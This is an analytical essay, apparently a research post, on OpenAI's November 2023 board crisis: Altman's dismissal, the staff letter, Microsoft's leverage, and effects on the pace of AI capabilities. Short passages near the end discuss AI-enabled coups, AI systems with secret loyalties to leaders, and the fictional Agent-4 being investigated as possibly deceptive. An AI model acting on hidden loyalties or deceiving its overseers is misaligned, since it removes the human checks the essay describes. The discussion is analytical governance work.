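When Musk's lawyer questioned him in May 2026, Altman said that he disagreed with the testimony against him and considered himself honest and trustworthy. This general denial does not refute specific examples such as the ChatGPT launch.

The day after Altman's dismissal, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that it had nothing to do with the company's safety, security or privacy practices. He blamed a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board" (Fortune, 2023). This fits the board's announcement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, but it is milder, because it makes the problem sound like a misunderstanding for which both sides were responsible.

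The agreement that brought Altman back provided for an investigation. A special committee of the new board, including Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns.

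The second of these findings, that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him. It is not an acquittal, though people sometimes treat it as one. A board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he has done would force it to, and the bylaws required no cause. WilmerHale's finding on discretion supports the directors' authority to dismiss Altman, but its findings on procedure weaken the case that they were well informed when they did so.

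OpenAI released the summary but not the full report, so outsiders cannot see which of Toner's or Sutskever's examples the lawyers examined or what they concluded about them. The committee also belonged to a board formed because Altman had won. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, and that he was too far removed by then to judge the investigation. His testimony agrees with the summary at least on procedure, since he called the directors' process "rushed" and attributed this to their inexperience in board matters.

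The directors also misjudged the consequences of dismissing Altman. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports WilmerHale's conclusion that they did not realise the dismissal would "destabilize" the company. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Even if the directors were right about Altman, they lacked information they needed about OpenAI's own staff.

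Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a less flattering explanation during the crisis. On the morning of Sunday 19 November, he emailed Nadella and other executives, including his communications chief, with Microsoft's "best understanding" of what had happened. In the opening, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), he writes that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues". *Why Sam Altman was fired* summarises the rest as a struggle over GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, together with bruised egos and a board that was not up to the job.

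Scott was not on the board, and Microsoft was working to bring Altman back that weekend. His email shows what Microsoft's leadership believed, and much of that probably came from people close to Altman. Still, Sutskever's own complaint about Pachocki shows there was a dispute over who ran research. That dispute could explain why Sutskever turned against Altman, but not why three directors who did not work at OpenAI agreed with Sutskever. They had their own complaints about how little the board was told.

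### The Q* report

A more dramatic explanation for Altman's dismissal appeared on the day he returned. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The two sources called the letter and the new algorithm key developments before the dismissal. The project behind the discovery, called Q*, could reportedly solve some math problems at the level of schoolchildren.

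If the report is right, the crisis looks much more like the plot of *AI 2027*, in which researchers see something alarming, write a memo, and a few people with authority step in. This resemblance may be why the story spread so widely, often in a stronger form than the original. As ForkLog's *Media* relays the report, the letter was one of many grievances behind the dismissal, along with the fear that OpenAI was selling its technology before it understood the risks.

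The evidence was thin from the beginning. Reuters had not been able to review the letter. Soon after its report came out, a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. The sources on both sides were unnamed, so readers could not tell which were better informed.

On-the-record statements by the directors and their appointees suggest that Q* was not the reason for the dismissal. Emmett Shear, whom the board had just hired as chief executive, wrote on 20 November that no specific disagreement about safety had led to it. Toner has denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down, and under oath she named no single cause. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review also rules out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as reasons. The company wrote that summary, but on this point it agrees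 with the directors it replaced, and they agree on little else.

Sutskever's testimony makes the theory even harder to believe. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a discovery in the autumn of 2023 cannot have given him the idea. The memo he wrote to persuade the directors is about lying and management, at least in the examples the lawyers put to him, and Q* does not come up in the published parts of his deposition. As chief scientist, he would have understood an alarming breakthrough better than any other director. If he had helped to fire Altman because of one, he would hardly have asked for Altman's return the following Monday, when nothing in the research had changed.

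The project was real, and reports later linked it to the o1 models that OpenAI released in 2024. Researchers may well have worried about it, and some may have told a director. But no sworn testimony published so far supports the claim that the project prompted the dismissal, and the better evidence is against that claim.

### A question about a person

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, whereas OpenAI's directors decided whether Altman should keep running the company. The directors also had the authority to decide whether OpenAI should keep using an AI system, because the bylaws place all the corporation's powers under the board. But OpenAI had no rule requiring that such decisions go to the board.

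OpenAI's founders had planned to require a board's approval before releasing potentially dangerous technology. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman suggested to Musk that they start a Safety Board, which would hold the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later, in an email OpenAI has published, Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

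The bylaws of January 2016 contain no clause requiring the board's consent to release a sufficiently dangerous model. Such a clause would have forced somebody at OpenAI to decide before each release whether the model was dangerous enough to need consent. ChatGPT might not have qualified, since it seemed a modest product at the time, but the directors would at least have had grounds to ask why nobody had told them about it. Without the clause, they could influence a release only if they heard about it in time.

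A person is also harder to investigate in secret than an AI. The researchers in *AI 2027* isolate copies of Agent-4, which cannot warn one another, and compare their answers. The directors could have interviewed OpenAI's executives one by one, but any of them might have told Altman, who could then have tried to win over one of the four signatories. Secrecy protected the majority but kept the directors from testing their evidence. The committee in *AI 2027* hears from researchers on both sides before it votes. OpenAI's directors heard from Sutskever and, through him, from Murati, but Altman learned of the case against him only after he had lost his job.

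The directors took a broad view of what they were entitled to put at risk. Sutskever recalled a meeting after the dismissal at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she could be right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these.

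Toner's reply makes sense for directors whose duty was to the mission, but it would have been more persuasive if the board had been deciding about a dangerous model. A vote to shelve Agent-4 changes which system OpenBrain uses, while the vote against Altman changed who ran OpenAI. The directors replaced him with Murati, who was already in charge of the company's technology.

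## How staff, Microsoft and investors reversed the decision

Four directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they needed several hundred people to keep working under his replacement. Employees, Microsoft and the other investors had no vote under OpenAI's bylaws on who ran the company, but they got the decision reversed within five days without needing a court or regulator to overrule the board.

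### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November the employees told the board in a letter that the way it had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had put OpenAI's work at risk. They objected that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive after only two days. Toner had told executives in a meeting that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission, and the employees repeated her remark in the letter, where nearly everyone at OpenAI could now read it.

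The signatories wanted every director to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. According to Mobile World Live, they also asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and the former director Will Hurd.

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. In a sentence quoted by The Guardian, they added that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Signing did not commit anyone to leave, but Brockman and Pachocki had already resigned on Friday, and dozens of employees announced their resignations after the board appointed Shear, so the directors had good reason to take the threat seriously.

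Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon, out of about 770 employees. Other counts are consistent with this rise. AllSides' *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023) gave about 667, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) at least 725, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* more than 730. The often-quoted figure of 745 is also from Monday. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of that day, or 97% of the staff. The final total was above 750, so only about 20 employees never signed.

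Altman knew about the letter before it reached the board. Field reports that he texted Murati that night to ask whether it was time to send it. The New Yorker later reported that he had worked from his house in San Francisco to plan his return, with help from Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive. The protest was therefore not entirely spontaneous, but this weekend campaign does not by itself explain the letter's 750 signatures.

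### The jobs at Microsoft

A threat is credible if the people making it are willing to carry it out. A threat of mass resignation often isn't credible, because each person who leaves gives up a salary and a team without knowing whether the others will follow.

Nadella's offer removed much of this risk. The news log on The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* puts his announcement that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft at 12:17 a.m. on Monday, California time, and the staff's threat to quit at 6:49 a.m. In making that threat, the employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone at OpenAI, according to 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. They could therefore leave and still work with the same colleagues under Altman and Brockman.

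OpenAI's researchers could probably have found good jobs without Microsoft, but not all in the same place. Later that morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement to hold the team together, because it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had started his own AI company that year.

Murati doubted that the number of signatures would move the directors. She told Altman that sending the letter "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep AGI out of his hands. She was working for Altman's return, so her summary of their views may not be fair. It does fit Toner's remark to the executives, since directors who would accept the end of the company could ignore a threat to end it.

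The jobs at Microsoft made that position harder to defend, even for someone who cared only about the mission. If OpenAI had collapsed and its staff had scattered, the frontier would have had one fewer company, at least for a while. If the staff had moved to Microsoft together, the same people would soon have been building the same kind of model for a company with ordinary shareholders and no nonprofit above it. The directors would have destroyed OpenAI and had no control over the people building the technology. Whatever the three remaining directors thought about this, the offer weakened their best reason for holding out.

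Microsoft had assured the employees of jobs but had not given them contracts. Nobody knew whether it could take on 770 people in a few weeks, or how many of them would leave. The directors had to guess, and a wrong guess would have been very hard to correct.

### Computing power and rights to the models

Microsoft could offer OpenAI's employees familiar machines as well as salaries. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and owned the datacentres in which OpenAI trained and ran its models. If the employees had moved, a board trying to rebuild OpenAI would have had to rent computing power from the company that had just hired its staff. This gave Microsoft leverage over the board even without threatening to cut off OpenAI's access.

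Nadella had wanted a strong position for some time. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports his testimony that Microsoft first supported OpenAI with discounted cloud computing but could no longer afford to once the bills grew. In a 2022 email, he complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on the partnership the following year. He wrote that it made no sense to spend so much "and not have control of destiny", and called for a new agreement that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's "know-how".

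By November 2023 Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology up to AGI, and the directors had not declared that AGI had been reached. Musk's complaint quotes Nadella as saying that month that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Nadella had reason to sound confident because he was trying to reassure customers. But with the models, the datacentres and most of the staff, Microsoft could probably have continued much of OpenAI's work.

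Microsoft would still have preferred not to hire OpenAI's staff, because its own products depended on OpenAI's models. Nadella spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated at OpenAI, and hiring everyone was his fallback if the talks failed. The directors' alternatives were much worse, since their talks with Anthropic had come to nothing and Shear was about to run a company without employees.

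### The tender offer and the investors

The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a tender offer led by Thrive Capital was pending. They couldn't sell their stakes in OpenAI on a stock exchange, so such an offer was their main chance to turn them into cash. The offer valued the company at about $86 billion, which made a stake of one hundred-thousandth worth about $860,000 on paper.

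Press reports during the crisis described this sale, and a possible second one for early investors, as at risk. Thrive went ahead after Altman returned. An employee who thought only about money would therefore have preferred Altman's return to OpenAI, because the sale would probably continue. A job at Microsoft was the second-best outcome, since it replaced the salary but left the employee with a stake in an almost empty company. Staying at OpenAI under Shear was the worst of the three because it put both the salary and the stake in danger.

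Given this ranking, an employee could sensibly sign without wanting to work at Microsoft. The threat was most useful if nobody had to carry it out. The ranking also makes the letter weaker evidence of what staff thought about Altman's honesty, because someone who suspected the board was right had the same reasons to sign.

The investors had no vote, but OpenAI would need their money again to pay for computing power. At the trial, Sutskever explained why the company had earlier turned to private investors: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Thrive reportedly all worked for Altman's return, and by Monday morning The Information was reporting that investors still hoped he would come back if the board resigned.

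By Monday the positions looked roughly like this.

| Party | What it could withhold | What it could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their work | Jobs at Microsoft or at another AI company |
| Microsoft | Computing power and further investment | Its rights to OpenAI's models, and any staff it hired |
| Other investors | The share purchase and future funding | Other investments, at the cost of much of what they had put into OpenAI |
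| The directors | Their consent to a new board and to Altman's return | Shear as chief executive, with few staff left |

### The missing explanation

Several people whose support the directors needed wanted a fuller explanation than the brief public accusation. Murati testified that she pressed the board for one (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). Nadella told the jury that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had allegedly been dishonest about, and called the dismissal "amateur city". Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen, wanted to see evidence.

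The employees had no explanation for the dismissal, and only a few people had seen the 52-page memo. They had to judge the decision by what they knew of Altman and what they might lose if he left. The directors also made it easy for Nadella to side with Altman. Nobody had given him a specific reason to distrust Altman, so he did not risk having to explain to Microsoft's shareholders why he had ignored one.

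The directors may have said so little partly because they could hardly publish the memo's screenshots without exposing Murati, whom they had just put in charge. According to Toner, Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. Sutskever also blamed "legal advice that wasn't very good".

An explanation from the board would not have changed the value of anyone's shares or Microsoft's interest in a working OpenAI, and much of the memo was secondhand, so Altman's supporters would have found plenty to attack. Murati did get some explanation. On the night of the 19th to the 20th, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. A few hours later, her name was first on the staff letter. She may have found the reasons inadequate, as her testimony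 suggests, or decided that they no longer mattered because the company was collapsing.

If the directors had convinced Murati before the announcement and agreed with her on what to tell the staff, they would have started the weekend with an interim chief executive who defended their decision, without having to persuade 770 people.

### Murati's part

Murati had complained about Altman before the crisis. In a September 2022 document, apparently shared with him directly, she wrote that constant panic about projects and goals created "chaos and churn", and that staff were always under pressure to change priorities. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly rather than through others. In her deposition for the trial, she stood by these criticisms but called them "completely management related". She agreed that he had set executives against one another and undermined her, but said she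 had still wanted him to stay.

These statements can all be true, since people often want a manager to change without wanting him fired. What she told the board is less clear. Fortune (2024) cites a New York Times report that she had complained to the directors about Altman's management. She denied this. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati may have answered the directors' questions without thinking of it as complaining, but by Toner's account she contributed more to the dismissal than her denial suggests.

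Toner and Murati also disagree about the days that followed. According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not understand that she was the person who could do so. Field reports Toner's complaint that Murati kept checking the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

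Murati gave her account of the crisis at a Bloomberg event in San Francisco in June 2026. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that she had felt clear at each moment about protecting the mission and the team, and that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her. A Chinese report on the same event, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), has a slightly different claim in its headline, that the company would have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. The remarks it quotes are closer to The Next Web's version. In them, Murati says she saw that the decision could be catastrophic, felt she had to act quickly, and believed that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she hadn't.

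She said she should have pushed harder for information, a better transition plan and more transparency. She also worried that too few people make the important decisions in AI, at OpenAI and elsewhere, and that the industry has too few structural checks on them. This concern is close to the old board's view of its own role, though she did not defend what the board had done.

Toner and Murati both think that Murati's choice mattered a great deal, but they disagree about whether she could have kept OpenAI together under the board's decision as well as under Altman. Toner's view that she could have done so has some merit, because Murati's support for the board would have deprived Altman of his most important ally inside the company and removed the first signature from the letter. But Brockman and Pachocki had resigned on Friday, before she publicly took a side, and Microsoft and the investors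 had interests that did not depend on her. Her support would probably have given the directors more time, though it is much less clear that it would have saved their decision.

### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever was more responsible for the dismissal than anyone else on the board, but on Monday he called for its reversal. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he deeply regretted his part. He later explained under oath, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," according to the Israeli technology site CTech. Observer reports that he called his change of sides a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate pass at the end of a game.

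By Monday he had seen from the resignations and the letter how badly he had misjudged the staff. He had changed his mind about the consequences of the dismissal but apparently not about Altman. At the trial he still defended the reason for the dismissal, saying that a company cannot reach a grand goal if its executives lack correct information.

Money is another possible motive. Sutskever told the jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026. It must have been worth far less in 2023, but it was still a fortune. He testified earlier that he had not been concerned about losing it. Witnesses have reason to say this, but he already had the stake when he signed the dismissal on Thursday, so either it mattered little to him or he had not seen that he was putting it at risk.

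Sutskever's change of sides had no formal effect. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so a majority was three. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had enough votes to keep Altman out, and in principle could have removed Sutskever from the board as they had the other two. By the end of Monday they were still refusing to resign.

But Sutskever had been the board's main accuser and its only remaining member who worked at OpenAI. While he supported the dismissal, the directors could point to a respected scientist who knew Altman well and considered him unfit to run the company. His reversal on Monday made the dismissal harder to defend, because he had written the case against Altman and now wanted him back.

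### Why one signature can matter

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such chains of decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) to explain why two groups with almost the same opinions can behave very differently. His best-known example is a riot, but the model can also apply to signing a letter.

Suppose ten people are deciding whether to sign the letter. Each has a threshold, the number of signatures that must already be on it before that person will sign. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 signs first, then the person with threshold 1 signs because there is now one signature, and so on until all ten have signed.

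If one threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the count stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a survey would show hardly any difference between the two groups.

F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. Once a letter has n signatures, the total can grow to F(n), and it stops growing when F(n) = n. In the first group, F(n) = n + 1 for every n from 0 to 9, so somebody is always ready to sign next until all ten have signed. In the second group, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so signing stops after one person.

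This example is an illustration, since nobody measured the thresholds of OpenAI's employees, and it leaves out much of what happened that weekend. It counts every signature equally, but Murati's and Sutskever's must have influenced more colleagues than most. The tender offer gave almost everyone a reason to sign, which would have lowered many thresholds at once. Some people were loyal enough to Altman to sign whatever the others did.

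Refusing also carries no penalty in the example. At OpenAI, hundreds of employees were posting hearts in support of Altman and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so those who stayed silent stood out. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. She was defending her own decision, but such pressure is plausible, and it would have grown as more people signed.

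The letter had around 500 signatures when it became public, which suggests that many employees needed little encouragement to sign, rather than each signing reluctantly because others had. If so, no single employee could have stopped it. Although 97% of employees eventually signed, we don't know how many would have done so on their own. Some probably would not have, and an explanation from the board, or a different stand by Murati, might have persuaded them not to.

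### What the directors could still bargain for

Although the directors had lost control of the company, only they could lawfully appoint a new board. Without their consent, Altman could have taken OpenAI's staff to Microsoft but not OpenAI itself. This gave the directors bargaining power, which explains why the agreement of Tuesday 21 November fell short of the staff's demands.

The directors could not keep their decision, but they set some conditions for reversing it. D'Angelo kept his seat, Taylor joined the board without Hurd, and Altman had to accept an investigation and stay off the board for the time being.

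Microsoft took part in choosing their successors. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the board that would serve if Altman returned. WIRED reports that the Microsoft group vetoed at least two and that one of the 14 later became a director. Nadella described Microsoft's contributions as suggestions, but the people who received them had good reason to follow them, given what Microsoft could do if the talks failed.

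### When AI does more of the work

After the letter became public, an OpenAI researcher wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". He was right, because most of the company's value lay in its staff. That may change as AI systems take over more of the research.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If leaders can replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders, they no longer need anyone's cooperation. The paper is mainly about governments and armies, and a board that lawfully dismisses its chief executive is not staging a coup. But like soldiers, OpenAI's employees had leverage because those in charge could not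 manage without them.

It is not clear who would gain if employees lost the power to threaten a walkout, which they used in 2023 to get the chief executive reinstated after the board fired him. The board of a largely automated company could dismiss its chief executive without worrying about a walkout, as long as the AI systems kept working for whomever it appointed. But a chief executive who controlled access to those systems could ignore both the staff and the board, as in Kastner's story about OpenBrain. Formal authority would then matter less than who has the passwords and whose instructions the AI follows.

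The leverage Microsoft had as a supplier of computing power would probably grow if AI companies replaced researchers with AI, because they would need fewer people and depend even more on whoever ran their datacentres. In a similar crisis, fewer employees might sign a letter of protest, and negotiations with the cloud provider might take longer.

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 give a rough idea of how far this has gone. The company estimated that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. If the share kept growing at anything like that pace, the argument would soon matter in practice.

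The figures have serious limits. Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models for the ratings, and outsiders cannot easily check either. Claude also does this work under human supervision, so the 26% would not simply continue if the staff left. Finally, the staff's leverage is not proportional to their share of the work. If people still lead the other 74%, and the company cannot train a new model without it, a walkout could stop nearly everything.

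The employees' leverage could therefore remain strong as long as a few essential tasks need people, then disappear quickly once AI can do those too, rather than declining in step with the figures. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff lose their importance within one summer. The story's dates are guesses, but a similarly sudden change could happen on a different schedule.

Employees would keep some leverage even after their work is no longer needed. They could still tell journalists or Congress what they have seen, as the whistleblower does in *AI 2027*, provided the company still lets them see what it is doing. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt rules against misuse by their own leaders, have their models checked for secret loyalties and share access to their most capable systems with several parties. Employees are in a better position to insist on such rules while their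 companies still need their work.

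## Whether the crisis changed the pace of AI capabilities

The directors voted on who should run OpenAI, but staff, Microsoft and investors undid the vote within five days. The turmoil might still have delayed a model OpenAI was working on, and rivals might have needed months to produce one as good. A story in which a few people redirect AI needs both a decision that affects what companies train and competitors who don't make up the difference.

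The board gave no instructions about models when it dismissed Altman. Nobody has reported that it stopped a training run. Shear could have stopped one, but he was chief executive for about two days and spent most of that time on the negotiations. If the crisis affected training, it was probably because researchers lost days or weeks of work and some later left.

### OpenAI's releases from GPT-4 Turbo to o1

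OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board announced the dismissal. Thirteen months later it released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The table lists the main releases with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

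| Date | OpenAI release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| 6 November 2023 and 25 January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, two preview versions | 126.0 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, improved version | 127.6 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.9 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |

The score for the GPT-4 Turbo previews comes from a newer edition of the index. GPT-4 scores 126.2 in that edition, so the two models were about equally capable. GPT-4 Turbo's main advantages were that it cost less to use and could handle much longer texts.

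The crisis fell in the 80 days between the two GPT-4 Turbo previews. The next version followed after 75 days, GPT-4o after another 34, and o1-preview 122 days after GPT-4o. The interval containing the crisis was therefore not unusual. But these intervals are weak evidence that OpenAI kept to its plans, because outsiders don't know what the plans were. GPT-4o, for example, might have been planned for March rather than May.

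Much of the work behind these models began before November 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI researchers including Sutskever published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which they had trained a model to judge each step of a maths solution, not just the final answer. The Q* project, which reports later linked to o1, also existed before the dismissal. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the training data cutoff for both GPT-4o and o1. This doesn't establish when OpenAI trained them, but it suggests that the company had already gathered much of the data.

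The crisis therefore did not give OpenAI the idea for reasoning models. It could still have made them arrive a little earlier or later.

### The GPT Store

OpenAI postponed one product and linked the delay to the crisis. At the conference where it presented GPT-4 Turbo, it announced a GPT Store for customised versions of ChatGPT made by users, and said the store would open later in November. On 30 November, OpenAI told the people building these versions that the store would open in early 2024 because "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy" (Bloomberg, 2023). Reuters' *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023) adds that OpenAI was still improving the customised chatbots in response to feedback, so the crisis may not explain the whole delay.

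According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT Store for custom chatbots and new ChatGPT subscription* (2024), the store opened on 10 January 2024, about six weeks after the end of November. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI had by then moved the opening to December, in which case the delay that followed may have been as short as ten days.

The GPT Store's delay did not make any model less capable, since the store only distributed custom versions of models that OpenAI had already trained. It did not stop people from making these versions either, and *Introducing the GPT Store* reports more than 3 million of them at the opening. The store was weeks from completion and slipped by six weeks at most. A training project with many months to go could perhaps absorb the same disruption without missing its date, though it could also slip by as much.

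### Why progress sped up in 2024

Progress at the frontier seems to have accelerated five months after the crisis. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. A critic of Altman could see a connection between this acceleration and the earlier departure of three of the directors who dismissed him.

The date of the change is much less certain than a single estimate suggests. Epoch took the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend to their scores. The line gives the best score at time t as a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T), where T is the date of the bend, so the score grows by b points a year before T and by b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for T and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. It then repeated the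 fit on randomly resampled data and got a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That interval begins eight months before the crisis and ends shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

The method may also put the bend too early. The index jumped in September 2024, when o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 130. A line of this kind can change direction but cannot jump, so it must start climbing before September to reach the higher score.

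Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, including the index. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted later models. Three measures showed an acceleration, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted these best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On this account, the acceleration began in September 2024, ten months after the crisis, with the arrival of reasoning models.

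The progress of other models supports this explanation. Since September 2024 the frontier has advanced about 14 points a year, but Epoch AI finds only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the largest model in its GPT series, in February 2025, and it scored about 5 points less than o1 had two months earlier. If the new board or a more powerful Altman had made OpenAI faster at everything, GPT-4.5 should have benefited too.

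Companies uninvolved in the crisis made similar gains once they adopted the technique. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with a score of 133.0. Less than four weeks later it released R1, which it had built by giving the same base model reasoning training. R1 scored 139.7.

The faster trend may not hold for all AI capabilities. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and training by trial and error works well. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts each. There is no good reason to connect this pattern with the change in OpenAI's board.

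### The frontier without OpenAI

To estimate roughly how much a disruption at OpenAI could have delayed the frontier, suppose that OpenAI had released nothing more after 17 November 2023 and that every other company had still released the same models on the same days. The real crisis only disrupted OpenAI, so any delay it caused there should have set the frontier back by less than losing the company entirely would have.

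Nothing would have changed in the first months, because GPT-4 was already out and no model scored higher until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, 104 days after the dismissal. The first missing record would have been GPT-4 Turbo's in April. The table shows how long it would then have taken another company to beat each of OpenAI's scores.

| OpenAI model | Score | First rival with a higher score | Wait |
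|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0), 20 June 2024 | 72 days |
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0), 20 June 2024 | 38 days |
| o1-preview | 135.9 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7), 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| o1 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.9), 25 March 2025 | 98 days |

The longest wait is a little over four months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, would have been the best model in the world that day even if OpenAI had done no work in the previous sixteen months.

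The first rival model to pass o1-preview was DeepSeek-R1, 130 days later. R1 is not on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models because OpenAI's o1 had already scored higher, so the first rival on that list to pass o1-preview is Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 194 days. We count R1 because it would have set a record if OpenAI had disappeared.

These figures depend on small choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after only 69 days, and the error margins of the two scores overlap almost completely. The wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 110 days if counted from 5 December 2024, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to o1. Epoch also sometimes revises old scores. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it changed the statistical method behind the index in November 2026, and all the scores here predate that change.

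The limit of about four months also applies only to the models in the table. OpenAI's o3, a more capable reasoning model than o1, came out in April 2025 and scored 147.1 in Epoch AI's newer edition. xAI's Grok 4 came out 84 days later and scored 0.15 points lower, which is a tie for most purposes. No rival scored higher than o3 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, 216 days after o3's release. If OpenAI had disappeared in 2023, it might therefore have left larger gaps later.

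The assumption about release dates matters more than any of this, because the other companies learned from OpenAI and would not have kept the same schedule without it. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it published graphs showing that the model's results improved with more training by trial and error and with more time to think. It kept most of the method secret, but rivals now knew that the approach worked and justified using a lot of computing power. DeepSeek's researchers credited o1 with introducing longer reasoning as a way to get better results. OpenAI has also said it saw signs that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If that is right, R1 could not have appeared in the same form on the same day without OpenAI, and the wait would have been longer than 130 days.

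Other effects would have shortened it. OpenAI's researchers would have taken their knowledge to jobs elsewhere, and its investors' money and the chips it was using would have become available to others. Companies also choose when to release a model, and one that could have taken the lead with an unfinished model might have released it sooner. Nobody can say which effects would have been stronger, so the calculation gives only an order of magnitude, which is months and probably not years.

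The calculation also covers only delays, so it doesn't limit how much the crisis might have sped OpenAI up, for instance by removing directors who would later have raised objections.

### If the board had not fired Altman

Without the crisis of November 2023, Altman and Brockman would have kept their seats on the board, and nobody would have resigned that Friday. Sutskever might have stayed at OpenAI, and some of the companies that he and others later founded might not exist. Microsoft would have supplied the same computing power, since OpenAI kept its contract through the crisis. The GPT Store would have opened some weeks earlier.

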